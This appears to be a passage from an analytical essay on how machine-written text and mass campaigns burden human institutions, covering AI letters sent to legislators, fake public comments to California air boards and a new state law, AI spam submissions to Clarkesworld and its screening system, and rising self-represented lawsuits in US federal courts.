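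The results for single issues are also less precise than the overall result. If the emails were spread evenly, each issue had about 2,700 of each type, and the margin of error was about two percentage points either way. The real difference on gun control could therefore be as large as the overall one, even though the reply rates were "virtually identical".

Some of GPT-3's letters contained signs that a machine had written them. One came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. The legislator who received it replied to ask about the name, but also agreed with the letter's position on guns and asked to meet. Another legislator, from a less affluent district, noticed that the letters were too formal for constituents there, who "write like they talk". However, published accounts of the study disagree about which of two sample openings GPT-3 wrote. The Brookings summary attributes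 the one about an appalling interview on the news to a student and the one that begins with good wishes to GPT-3, while The New Republic reverses the attributions.

### The costs and effects that went unmeasured

Weiss tested whether a website would accept and publish machine-written comments, and Kreps and Kriner tested whether such text could get a reply. Neither experiment recorded how long staff spent on the messages, whether genuine correspondents waited longer as a result, or whether any official changed a decision.

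At the reported rates, the legislators sent about 5,300 replies. If reading an email takes one minute and answering it takes another five (both guesses), the experiment used roughly 980 hours, or eight minutes per legislator, which is too little to create a backlog. A campaign that sent each office 500 letters instead of five could create one, but the experiment does not show how reply rates would change under that load. Staff might answer fewer letters of every type, including those from genuine constituents.

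The Brennan Center cites an estimate by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises Congress on its operations, that many congressional offices devote about half of their staff resources to constituent communications. In written testimony to a House committee, Neblo (2025) said that about one in seven US adults contact their member of Congress in a given year, and that even this regularly overwhelms staff. If an LLM persuaded another one in seven to write, the number of correspondents would double even though none of them were fake.

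Any effect on decisions is harder to estimate. In the New Republic article, a former congressman writes that his briefing memos usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls about a coming vote, so a fake campaign could plausibly influence a legislator's judgment. But Kreps and Kriner sent only a handful of letters to each person and argued both sides of every issue, so their experiment was unlikely to shift a tally by much.

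### Newer tests

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on officials with a current model, and it's hard to guess whether reply rates would be higher or lower. Newer models seldom make mistakes like the one about Rebecca Johnson, and the Brennan Center observed that GPT-4 handled the gun-control letters more consistently than GPT-3. But officials now expect machine-written mail, and some resent it. In *Arguing with the Machine*, a statement to people who write in, the elected representative McCabe promises to answer serious questions but refuses to treat "machine-generated political manifestos" as genuine engagement. If many officials feel the same way, polished letters could now get fewer replies than clumsy ones, including letters that real constituents had a chatbot polish.

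Related studies have looked at the public instead of officials. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) started from Kreps and Kriner's result and studied how people's attitudes and behaviour change once they know that messages may be machine-written. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) covers a petition website that gave its users an AI writing tool. Raters scored petitions written with access to the tool higher for quality (3.43 against 2.73) and persuasiveness (3.12 against 2.46), but the petitions' outcomes didn't improve. This is a reason not to assume that better text gets better results, though officials with a duty to read everything may respond differently from petition signers, who choose what to read.

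In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used archived comments, so their test took up no official's time. They collected 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, along with the proposed and final rules. They then asked LLMs how proposed rules should change and compared the answers with what people had argued. Only 18 to 30% of the models' feedback matched real comments. The models' criticisms were broad and contained fewer citations and less personal experience. For most of the models, the answers were far closer to government perspectives than to those of labour unions.

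A low match rate suggests that a flood of comments from a general-purpose chatbot would misrepresent what the public thinks, even if real people sent them all. Weiss's model had less of this problem because he had trained it on real comments about almost the same policy. A low match rate doesn't prove that the feedback was poor, since a point that no human commenter made could still be good.

Archives can also provide evidence about influence, which the live experiments lacked. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to provisions that agencies added to final rules, and found that in 26% of these matches the agency had adopted the commenter's wording. An LLM did the labelling, and a manual check of 70 cases confirmed 80% of its labels. Detailed comments can evidently affect a rule, but an archive can't show how staff would cope if the number of detailed comments suddenly rose tenfold.

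### Deception and officials' time

Both experiments deceived public servants who hadn't agreed to take part, and used channels that other people rely on. For up to nine days, most of the comments on Idaho's docket were attributed to people who didn't exist, and some described invented illnesses or careers. A journalist or campaigner who read the docket during that time would have got a false picture of public opinion.

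Weiss argued that the demonstration served the public because federal websites still had weaknesses that security experts had warned about for years. He submitted only about a thousand comments, spaced them out to avoid overloading the site, withdrew them promptly and kept his submission program private. He also opposed criminal penalties for bot comments, arguing that such penalties would deter researchers while malicious senders ran almost no risk of getting caught.

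These precautions count in his favour, but he could have learned nearly as much with less deception. A web form works the same way whether or not the agency has approved the test, so he could have asked a senior CMS official for permission without spoiling the result. The raters could also have judged comments that he had never submitted. The best argument for not asking is that CMS might have refused, or agreed and then kept the findings quiet. It isn't clear that he needed to submit most of the comments on the docket to make his point, although a much smaller test would not have reached the block that came after 897 comments.

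Kreps and Kriner had a stronger case for deception, because staff who knew about the experiment would have read their mail more suspiciously. Political scientists have long used the same method, called an audit study, to test whether legislators discriminate against constituents with, for example, Hispanic or Black names. For *Legislator Responsiveness to Racialized Constituencies in Mexico*, Múzquiz and Alcocer (2025) emailed all 626 of the country's federal legislators as simulated constituents. Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023), a team that included Kreps, avoided deception by recruiting 120 people to play legislative staffers and answer emails with AI assistance. But volunteers don't have a real office's backlog or voters to worry about.

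The Cornell project went through an extra ethics review, and the researchers phoned about 30 offices beforehand to ask how much email they received, Gothamist reported. The New Republic says that every legislator received an explanation afterwards, while Gothamist mentions contact with only some. An explanation matters because people had acted in good faith; one legislator, for example, had written a personal reply to "Margaret", supposedly a 15-year-old whose friend had had an abortion.

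Such an experiment can also do harm by giving legislators a reason to distrust letters from people they don't know. Daniel Linville, a West Virginia delegate, told the commentator Erick Erickson about the study, and Erickson's column, *There Probably Needs to Be a Law*, wrongly told readers that AI had generated all the letters.

Taking eight minutes of each legislator's time seems reasonable for evidence about a threat to their own mail, provided that all of them learned the truth afterwards. The burden grows if many research teams do the same, since they would be writing to the same few thousand offices.

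## The comment campaigns against California's clean-air rules

Kreps and Kriner sent each legislator too few letters to affect a decision. In 2025 a far larger batch of emails reached a regional board in California before a close vote, and people have argued ever since about who sent them and whether they affected the vote.

The South Coast Air Quality Management District (AQMD) regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years drafting amendments to Rules 1111 and 1121, which cover furnaces and water heaters. The amendments set manufacturers a target of 30% electric sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, with a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance sold beyond the targets. Staff estimated that the changes would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The board rejected them 7 to 5 on 6 June 2025, and South Coast AQMD's *Proposed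 Amended Rules 1111 and 1121* confirms that the older, weaker versions remain in force.

More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules had arrived by then. The board normally receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026.

### A campaign with guaranteed results

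The emails came from a campaign run by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant who hasn't said who paid for it. Klink is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the gas utility SoCalGas. He hired CiviClick, a Washington company that sells software for organising letters to officials and advertises it as "AI-powered".

Two months after the vote, Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described the campaign in a sponsored article in Campaigns and Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. Halfway through, the AQMD amended the rules, and staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. The campaign started again, and the second round produced three times as many emails as the first. If the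 two rounds account for all the emails, the first produced roughly 5,000 and the second roughly 15,000, which together is at most one email for every 25 people contacted.

Klink said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and met its targets early, and called the messages "real emails from real voters". Such a guarantee gives a vendor a reason to fake messages to reach its target, as the lead generators did in the FCC campaign, but it isn't evidence that CiviClick faked anything.

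Nobody has published how many hours staff spent on the emails. At one minute each, the rate assumed for the earlier dockets, 20,000 emails would take about 333 hours, or two months of one person's time. That is a nuisance for an agency of this size, but much less serious than the possibility that the emails misled the board.

### Other pressures on the board

Federal agencies have no duty to weigh the number of comments, and the FCC's commissioners probably ignored it. The South Coast board seems more likely to care, because many of its members are mayors, councillors and county supervisors who have to face local voters. Evan George of UCLA, who watched the hearing, recalls in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) that many members mentioned concerned citizens when explaining their votes. One of them, Carlos Rodriguez, said that some constituents were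 ready to run him out of town. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink also believes that CiviClick's work made the difference, but made that claim in a sponsored article and, as a consultant, has an interest in saying so.

But the board had plenty of other reasons to hesitate:

- Almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, by Klink's count. SoCalGas and its allies had encouraged mayors to write, testify and pass resolutions.
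- About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents among them worried about the cost of new appliances and the strain on the power grid.
- Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023.

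Supervisor V. Manuel Perez (2025) said he voted no because of the financial burden on homeowners and small businesses. He could have reached that view without reading any of the emails, or he could have concluded from them that voters shared it.

Clevinger said that the campaign "won by one vote", but the emails probably had to move two members to decide the outcome. If one of the seven opponents had switched, the result would have been a 6–6 tie, and a tied motion normally fails. The emails may have moved two members, but nobody can tell from the public record.

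### Five replies from 172 people

Staff found some of the emails odd. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Many came from a single CiviClick address but appeared under different people's names, Takemura reported in Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Neither detail is strong evidence that the emails were fake, since a platform could relay thousands of genuine messages through one address, and a real supporter may well sign a letter without noticing whom it thanks.

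The agency's cybersecurity team asked 172 of the supposed senders whether they had sent a comment or authorised someone else to send it. Five replied. Two said yes, and three said they knew nothing about it.

Unless all three had forgotten pressing a button, this establishes that some emails went out under the names of people who hadn't agreed to them. It says almost nothing about how many. Suppose for a moment that the five were a random sample of all the senders. The lower end of a 95% interval is the rate $p$ at which three or more denials in five replies would occur only 2.5% of the time:

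$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k} = 0.025,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.147$. The upper end, where three or fewer denials would be equally unlikely, is about 0.947. In other words, between 15% and 95% of the emails could have been misattributed, or anything from about 3,000 to 19,000 of them.

The five were not a random sample, because they chose to answer. Someone who learns that a stranger has used their name has more reason to reply than someone who sent an email and moved on. If only 17 of the 172 people, or 10%, had never heard of the message, replies from three of them and two of the other 155 would have given the agency the same result. The bias could also run the other way. If the fake emails carried dead or mistyped addresses, the enquiry never reached the people whose names they used. Without assumptions about the 167 who did not reply, the share of the 172 who had never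 heard of the message could be anywhere from 1.7% to 98.8%.

The agency rightly concluded that it had too few replies to judge the whole batch. Others described the replies less carefully. In *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, Nichols, a former chair of California's state air regulator, wrote that "a majority of respondents" had disowned their comments, which was correct but left out that only five people had responded. A coalition of local-government associations told legislators that "many" people had disowned their comments, according to *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill that the episode helped inspire.

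The agency would have done better to pick 100 senders at random and keep phoning until nearly all of them had answered. That would have given an estimate of the rate with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Cutting the margin to five points by sending more enquiries of the same kind would have taken about 385 replies. At the response rate it got, the agency would have had to write to some 13,000 people, and the replies would still have come only from those who chose to answer.

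Supporters of the rules have tried another approach, building a searchable database from the agency's records, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, where residents can look themselves up. The site lists a Sacramento firm called Swing Strategies as a second bulk submitter, besides CiviClick. A database like this can collect more individual cases, but it can't provide a rate either, because people who find their names and remember commenting have no reason to get in touch.

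### Did AI write the emails?

Early headlines called the comments AI-generated, though the Los Angeles Times story under one of them said it wasn't clear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger later told the Times and Canary Media that CiviClick hadn't used its AI tools in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers them to clients for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is "highly skeptical" of the denial.

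The public evidence that AI generated the emails is thin, and we don't know whether it did. The evidence consists mainly of CiviClick's advertising and Clevinger's boast that the campaign sent personalised messages instead of form letters. But personalised messages don't require AI. Templates produced a million differently worded comments for the FCC in 2017, and people can also edit a draft themselves. The AQMD examined language patterns and metadata and found the emails suspect, but it did not conclude that AI had generated them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

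It also matters less than the coverage suggests, since a message sent without the named resident's consent is fake whoever or whatever wrote it.

### The Bay Area and North Carolina

A smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area left better evidence of misattribution. The Common Sense Coalition, a project of the Bay Area Council, a business group, used the Speak4 platform to email board members of the regional air district, asking for more study of the economic effects of air-quality rules. Because the emails went privately to board members, they didn't appear in any public docket. They came to light only when a watchdog group obtained 85 of them through a records request, as CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities* recounts. The San Francisco Chronicle then found at least ten people who said they had never sent the emails in their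 names.

Ten out of 85 is 12%, which is a minimum for the whole batch because anyone the Chronicle didn't reach could only raise the figure. This finding is firmer than the AQMD's, although the campaign was less than a two-hundredth of the size.

Speak4 also advertises its use of AI, but the coalition says its campaign didn't use any. The Los Angeles Times corrected Nichols's article on this point.

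In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended a one-year delay to a rule that would phase out gas water heaters. Green (2026) reported in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that Chevron had given the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council didn't answer questions about what the payment was for. The payment came after the Chronicle exposed the emails in March, so it is weak evidence that Chevron funded them.

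CiviClick's name had also come up in North Carolina, where officials received mass emails supporting a gas pipeline in 2025. Two county commissioners wrote back to the apparent constituents and found that these people hadn't sent the messages and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. Replying to a few emails is about the easiest check there is, but it works best for officials who receive a manageable number and would have answered anyway.

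### Investigations, a portal and a new law

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. No formal investigation had begun by mid-March, and no prosecutor appears to have announced any findings since. This is a large gap because New York's investigators had subpoena power in the FCC case, and a regional air agency making enquiries has no comparable power.

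The AQMD has been considering a secure comment portal, and in June it was looking at verifying that a human had made each submission. A test for bots would stop software from posting comments directly, but it wouldn't show that the person submitting a comment was the one named on it. Planning specialists have suggested asking for a ZIP code, which honest commenters could easily provide, but so could a firm with a database of voters.

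Sending each commenter a confirmation link would be a stronger check, provided that the agency also verified the email address, but it could exclude real people. Only two of the 172 confirmed their comments when a cybersecurity team contacted them unexpectedly. At that rate, the 20,000 emails would have shrunk to about 230. A link that arrives within seconds would surely get more confirmations, but nobody knows how many more. Plummer, who wants the fakes investigated, worries that new safeguards will discourage people from taking part.

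California's legislature acted faster than its prosecutors. Senate Bill 1159 passed without a single vote against it on the final roll calls, 74–0 and 37–0, as LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The law has three main parts:

1. AI systems don't count as a "person" or "member of the public" under the state's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking.
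2. People may still use AI for their own dealings with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".
3. Nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency.

The third part fills a gap in California's older law on bots, which covers attempts to sell something or sway an election but not emails to an air board. But the new ban applies only when AI is used. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick used none, the ban wouldn't have covered the South Coast campaign, even if every name on the emails had been stolen. The section also sets no penalty of its own. A ban on submitting comments in other people's names without their consent, by any method, would have fitted the known facts better.

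Agencies may also use detection tools that a separate state law requires AI companies to provide. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes those tools as covering audio, images and video, so they would be little use on an email. The committee's staff doubted that the bill's first part would change much, because no agency treats AI systems as people anyway. Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They feared that an agency could ignore an inconvenient commenter by declaring them to be an AI, and that checking whether commenters are human would mean questioning people who have a legal right to comment anonymously.

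### Filters and AI-written objections elsewhere

Some governments have reacted to suspected floods by discarding submissions in bulk. Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block submissions to a consultation on the national energy plan, and dismissed responses in batches. German authorities also dismissed comments on environmental impact assessments in batches. Schmitz and colleagues include both cases in their survey and judge that such measures appear effective. The measures do reduce the load, but a case from New Mexico gives reason to doubt that they remove the right submissions.

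New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, examined all 17,419 comments on an air permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* that between 10,000 and 10,600 were copies of one form letter in favour, sent from about 9,000 internet addresses. About 4,700 others, mostly opposed, came from just 17 addresses. A limit of ten comments per address would have removed at least 4,500 of the second group and hardly any of the first. But the letters in favour had prompted the investigation, after residents said that canvassers had visited them and their names had then appeared on letters without their permission. The limit would have left those letters in place and tilted the record towards the developer.

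Torrez wrote that the addresses didn't establish who was responsible for any particular comment, or anyone's intent. He asked the environment department to keep its records, mark the flagged comments as unverified, and get a ruling on whether they should count as evidence of public interest. He also suggested reopening the comment period if nobody could verify them. This approach is slower than blocking flagged comments, but it allows genuine commenters caught by the filter to be heard. The department had already changed its portal in August, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

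In Britain, it is mostly clear who the senders are. A couple in Kent designed a service called Objector after spending hundreds of hours opposing a conversion near their home. It scans a planning application for grounds to object, ranks them by likely impact, and drafts letters, speeches for the planning committee and videos aimed at councillors. The Californian law's preamble cites such British platforms as proof that the threat is real, but its second part would let a resident use one for a personal objection.

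Consultations on local plans, which set out where an English council will allow building, have also drawn more and longer responses, and sources in the survey attribute the change to AI. Councils have begun using AI tools to analyse the sentiment of large numbers of comments. These tools may help a council see how many residents dislike a proposed site, but a planning officer still has to work out whether each objection raises a valid point about roads, drainage or the council's own policies.

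## Clarkesworld and other fiction magazines

Government agencies don't pay people for their comments, but many fiction magazines pay for the stories they accept. When chatbots made stories easy to produce, these magazines began receiving submissions from people who mainly wanted the money. In February 2023 the online science fiction magazine Clarkesworld had to stop taking submissions. Its editor, Neil Clarke, was running an online bookshop when he started the magazine with two colleagues in 2006 (Liptak, 2026, *20 years of trials and tribulations*). Clarke also writes the magazine's submission software, so he could count what arrived and change how the magazine handled it.

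### An open door and 12 cents a word

Clarkesworld took stories all year round, welcomed unknown writers, charged no fee and paid 12 cents a word. Promoters of online "side hustles" were telling their followers to make quick money with ChatGPT and giving them lists of magazines to submit to. Clarke said in an interview carried by LAist that Clarkesworld was on one of those lists. Other editors told him they had the same problem. *A Concerning Trend* (Clarke, 2023) reports that the problem was worst at well-known magazines that were always open, and milder at those with short submission windows or lower pay.

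A 4,000-word story would earn $480 if accepted. Clarkesworld published 90 original pieces in 2023, according to the *Year-in-Review* survey by Locus, the field's trade magazine. At the usual rate of about 13,000 submissions a year, that is roughly one in 150. Someone who assumed average odds would value a submission at a little over $3, which is a poor return on a week of writing but a decent one on a minute with a chatbot. The real odds for machine-generated stories were close to zero, but the people submitting them may not have known that.

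Clarke had already dealt with a slower version of the problem. Since early in the pandemic, a few people had been sending in stolen stories, at first under a new name and later reworded by software. One submission in 2021 was a garbled copy of a story from 1956. Clarke banned the senders, who were few enough to be only a nuisance.

### Bans rose fivefold, submissions by about two-thirds

Clarkesworld normally received about 1,100 submissions a month. By 20 February 2023, it had received about 700 legitimate submissions and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to figures Clarke gave in a New York Times interview, which Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* quotes. Legitimate stories were arriving at about the normal rate, 35 a day, and machine-written ones added 25 a day, raising the total by about two-thirds.

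Bans rose much faster, from about 100 people in January to more than 500 in February before Clarke closed submissions. He posted a chart of the monthly bans, which some readers mistook for a chart of submissions. One reader, in an email published in Marginal Revolution's *One path for science fiction submissions?* (2023), concluded from it that the magazine had received fewer than 20 submissions a month until October 2022 and about 50 that December. Those are roughly the numbers of people Clarke banned. People who claimed that submissions quintupled also confused bans with submissions. Tech Newsday's *Clarkesworld cancels article submissions after an increase in AI-written stories* (2023) reported "thousands of submissions in a matter of days", which Clarke's counts rule out.

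Clarke said he recognised the machine-written stories by traits of the document, the writing and how it was submitted. He wouldn't give details, because he didn't want to help the senders and because some of the patterns, such as regional trends, could incriminate honest writers. The prose was a strong clue at the time. Sheila Williams, the editor of Asimov's Science Fiction, received several stories called "The Last Hope" and said she could tell from the first sentence that they would be unreadable. Nobody outside Clarkesworld has checked Clarke's figures. He was sure that he had missed some machine-written stories, so the true number was probably above 500.

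If staff needed two minutes (a guess) to open and reject each story and ban its sender, all 500 would have taken about 17 hours. That is a burden for a small magazine but hardly enough to shut it, and the growth in submissions was the greater worry. More than 50 arrived before noon on 20 February, and Clarke closed the form. He expected machine-written stories to outnumber legitimate ones by the end of the month. That would have required more than 60 machine-written stories a day over the last eight days, which looked plausible after that morning. All the stories also sat in the same queue, so staff had to work through the junk to find the ones they wanted.

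### Why Clarke rejected fees, post and detectors

Clarke's announcement attracted about eight million views and plenty of advice. He ruled out detectors because they were unreliable, fees because they would exclude too many legitimate authors, and printed submissions because they weren't viable for the magazine.

A fee would have deterred the side hustlers, since even $3 would have cancelled nearly all of the expected gain calculated above. But an honest writer with average odds has the same expected gain, so the fee would cancel that too. With 150 submissions for every acceptance, writers would together pay about $450 for each story the magazine bought, almost as much as the author of a 4,000-word story would receive. New writers would lose the most, because they typically get many rejections before their first sale.

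A $3 fee would also hurt writers abroad, since it is a larger share of a day's pay in some countries than in others, and paying a foreign website can be difficult. In 2025 Clarkesworld received stories from 133 countries, and almost 40% of its submissions, or about 5,800, came from outside the United States, according to *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026). India, Nigeria and Brazil were among the ten largest sources.

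Mailing a manuscript also costs money, and far more from Lagos than from New Jersey. Requiring postal submissions would have stopped most of the spam, since someone with a side hustle is unlikely to print and mail fifty stories. But it would have added weeks of delay for writers overseas and made an online magazine handle paper.

Commercial AI-text detectors would have cost writers nothing to use, but would have wrongly flagged some of their work as machine-generated. Even a low false positive rate produces many wrong accusations when most submissions are human. Solarpunk Magazine says detectors misjudge writers of colour, neurodivergent writers and people writing in a second language more often than others. Clarke also thought no short-fiction magazine could afford to build a paid detector into its submission process, and noted that one company selling detection also sold a tool for evading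 it.

Clarke worried that editors would adopt measures even harder on newcomers, such as inviting only known authors or blocking whole regions. The first waves of machine-written stories came mostly from outside the United States, but by early 2026 he called the US the primary producer. A magazine that had banned submissions from certain countries in 2023 would still be excluding honest writers there without blocking the largest source of machine-written stories.

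### A separate queue for suspicious stories

Clarkesworld reopened in March 2023 with a screening process that Clarke had built himself. He described it in a blog post two years later:

1. Software checks each submission for signs that it is machine-written or plagiarised. Clarke keeps the signs secret and changes them regularly. The only one he has disclosed is that he had already flagged the author.
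2. Stories that raise no suspicion go to the slush readers, who make the first selection from unsolicited work. The rest go to a separate queue that only Clarke reads.
3. If Clarke is certain that a story is generated or plagiarised, he bans the sender. If he is 99% convinced, he rejects the story and flags the author for scrutiny next time.
4. If he thinks the software was wrong, he looks for the cause and moves the story to the main queue. The magazine has published some of these.

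The system protects the main queue but doesn't save time, and Clarke says it has added a substantial amount of work for him. If another 500 machine-written stories arrive and the software catches them, the slush readers still see their usual 35 or so a day, and honest writers get their answers on time. Clarke says the magazine has since withstood much worse surges than the one that closed it. The obvious weakness is that the second queue depends on one person.

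An honest writer whom the software wrongly suspects usually waits longer, from a few hours to a couple of weeks, which does much less harm than an automatic rejection. Clarke found no indication that false positives had affected the final choice of stories, though he could only record the mistakes he noticed. If he was 99% sure that a writer had used AI and was wrong, the writer would get a rejection and a flag, and probably never learn why.

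The main queue seems healthy, since rejections took two days on average in September 2026, according to Duotrope, a site where writers log their submissions. Writers also have to declare that they didn't use AI and wait seven days after a rejection before sending another story, according to an unofficial summary of the guidelines by Bryme. The wait is a rate limit that barely affects someone who takes a month to write a story, but a spammer can get around it by using a second name.

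The Chicago Review of Books (2024) reported that other magazines, including The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction and Flash Fiction Online, had the same trouble in early 2023. At Asimov's, at least 294 of the 1,149 stories submitted in December 2023, about a quarter, were AI-generated, although only the editors' judgment supports that count. Williams told Locus that tools Clarke had developed helped weed out the AI-generated stories.

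### Volumes and submission windows since 2023

Clarkesworld received 14,805 submissions in 2025, or 1,233 a month, not counting stories that led to bans. This was about 130 a month more than in 2024. Suspicious stories rose by about the same amount, so the number of other submissions hardly changed. By May 2025 the magazine had banned thousands of people.

The early machine-written stories were generated from start to finish, but Clarke now increasingly sees stories that people may have written partly with AI or translated with it. These are harder to be sure about, but he rejects them quickly, and none reached the second round in 2025. The magazine still accepted slightly more stories than the year before, so the extra submissions don't seem to have crowded out the good ones. But they did take up time Clarke had meant to spend on submission windows for stories in other languages, which was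 a loss for some of the foreign writers he had tried to protect.

Magazines that open only for short periods have been flooded too. Uncanny Magazine received 2,800 stories in two weeks in 2025, nearly 190 a day. In the magazine's *The Uncanny Valley*, its editor, Michael Damian Thomas, calls AI "a big reason" for the number but doesn't say how many of the stories involved AI. Uncanny threatens to bar anyone who hides their use of AI. Thomas says the threat has had little or no effect, and he hasn't blocked anybody, because the magazine doesn't use detectors.

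Strange Horizons caps the number of stories instead. In 2025 it planned three windows that would close after 1,000, 300 and 500 submissions, and its October 2026 window had a cap of 1,000. The magazine doesn't give AI as the reason. A cap guarantees that staff never have more to read than they planned, but it also favors people who submit early, which is easier with a chatbot. If a quarter of the first 1,000 stories were machine-written, the same share as at Asimov's in December 2023, they would take 250 places from human writers.

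### Stories that got past the editors in 2026

Editors could rely on machine-written stories being bad in 2023, but several magazines found in 2026 that they had published some. Translunar Travelers Lounge (2026) removed a story from its February issue after others accused the author of using AI and several pseudonyms to sell work across the field. The magazine's investigation found that she had broken the rules by submitting under different names in the same reading period. Solarpunk Magazine removed two stories from its March issue after concluding that one person had sent both under different names. According to Apex Book Company's *AI Statement*, Apex Magazine also removed a story and struck another from an anthology's shortlist.

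The evidence about names is firmer than the evidence about AI. Solarpunk Magazine took no action at first because other publishers' suspicions relied partly on AI detectors, which it considers unreliable and unethical. It changed its mind after the author refused to discuss craft with editors or show them notes and early drafts, and ignored the magazine's own attempts to get in touch. This behaviour is suspicious but doesn't prove that the author used AI. A writer commenting on the magazine's statement pointed out that people who make up a story as they go may have no notes or drafts to show. Apex has said it won't ask authors for them.

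Highly specific calls for stories may be especially vulnerable. Short Story Rex's *July 2026* (2026), a newsletter about short fiction, discusses a report by Bona Books, a small press that accepted a story it later believed to be machine-written. The newsletter argues that an editor's detailed wish list can be used as a prompt. It also blames editors for choosing stories by their premise, since Bona Books accepted the story despite noticing serious weaknesses in the draft. This criticism seems fair, but it would be little help in spotting better-written fakes.

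Wrongful accusations are hard to count, because a writer can rarely prove that no machine was involved. In December 2026 The Martello Journal's *We Got Hosed* (2026) apologised for publishing text that its editors were "very confident" was AI-generated, though the contributor denied it. The editors withheld the contributor's name because they weren't experts and didn't want to act as judge and jury. The literary magazine Granta was less careful with a disputed prize story it had hosted on its website. According to Futurism, Granta's publisher said that her team had asked the chatbot Claude whether the story was AI-generated, and it answered that a human had almost certainly not written it unaided. A general chatbot's answer is weak evidence, since nobody knows how often it says the same about human work.

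Honest writers already fear such mistakes. Short Story Rex describes authors worrying about dashes and other ordinary devices that readers now associate with chatbots. In Apex Magazine's *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI*, editor Lesley Conner writes that she feels she has to treat every author as a suspect, and that the affair made her question her career for the first time in 15 years.

Bona Books now talks to authors to check whether they understand the stories they submitted, according to Words Deferred's *Publishers, Authors, and AI Detection*. The blogger considers this a good way to catch people looking for quick money, but slow and hard to scale. Interviews needn't cover every submission, though. At an hour each, interviewing the writers of 90 accepted stories would take 90 hours a year, whereas interviewing everyone who submitted to Clarkesworld in 2025 would have taken more than seven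 years of full-time work. Some honest writers could come across badly in an interview because they are shy or write English better than they speak it.

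## Courts and people who sue without a lawyer

When machine-written stories threatened to swamp Clarkesworld, Neil Clarke closed the submission form the same day. US federal courts, by contrast, can't decline cases wholesale, only Congress can add judges, and people have had a statutory right to sue without a lawyer since 1789, as Shah and Levy (2026) explain in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. People who do so are called self-represented litigants, or "pro se" litigants in US courts.

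Clarke could also reject a story without giving reasons, but a lawsuit requires several people to act. A clerk opens a case and puts the complaint, the document that starts it, on the public record. The plaintiff pays $405 or asks a judge to waive the fee. The defendant then has to answer the complaint or ask the judge to dismiss it, because anyone who ignores a lawsuit risks losing by default. The judge has to rule on that request and any later ones. Since the Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Haines v. Kerner*, judges have also had to read self-represented litigants' papers generously and often overlook technical defects, so a muddled complaint can take longer than a clear one. TechRound describes a case in which clerks read, recorded and published every page before the court dismissed it for lack of a valid claim.

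### More plaintiffs, and more paperwork per case

Shah and Levy used records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved a self-represented litigant. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, which ended that September, but rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The 2025 share amounted to 41,490 cases, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before ChatGPT. This increase accounted for 59% of the growth in all civil filings.

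Nearly all the growth came from people suing without a lawyer. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell slightly.

Each case also generates more paperwork. Every motion, response, order and scheduling notice adds an entry to the docket. In the 54 district courts with full records, self-represented cases filed in spring 2025 produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than such cases did before ChatGPT. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87%:

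$$2.58 \approx 1.87 \times 1.38.$$

Entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers on both sides, from 18.2 to 22.5. Entries are only a rough measure of work, since a one-line scheduling notice counts as much as a forty-page motion.

Courts still resolve about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as they did before the pandemic. They may have had spare capacity, or they may be giving each case less attention, as the overloaded patent examiners did. Shah and Levy's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

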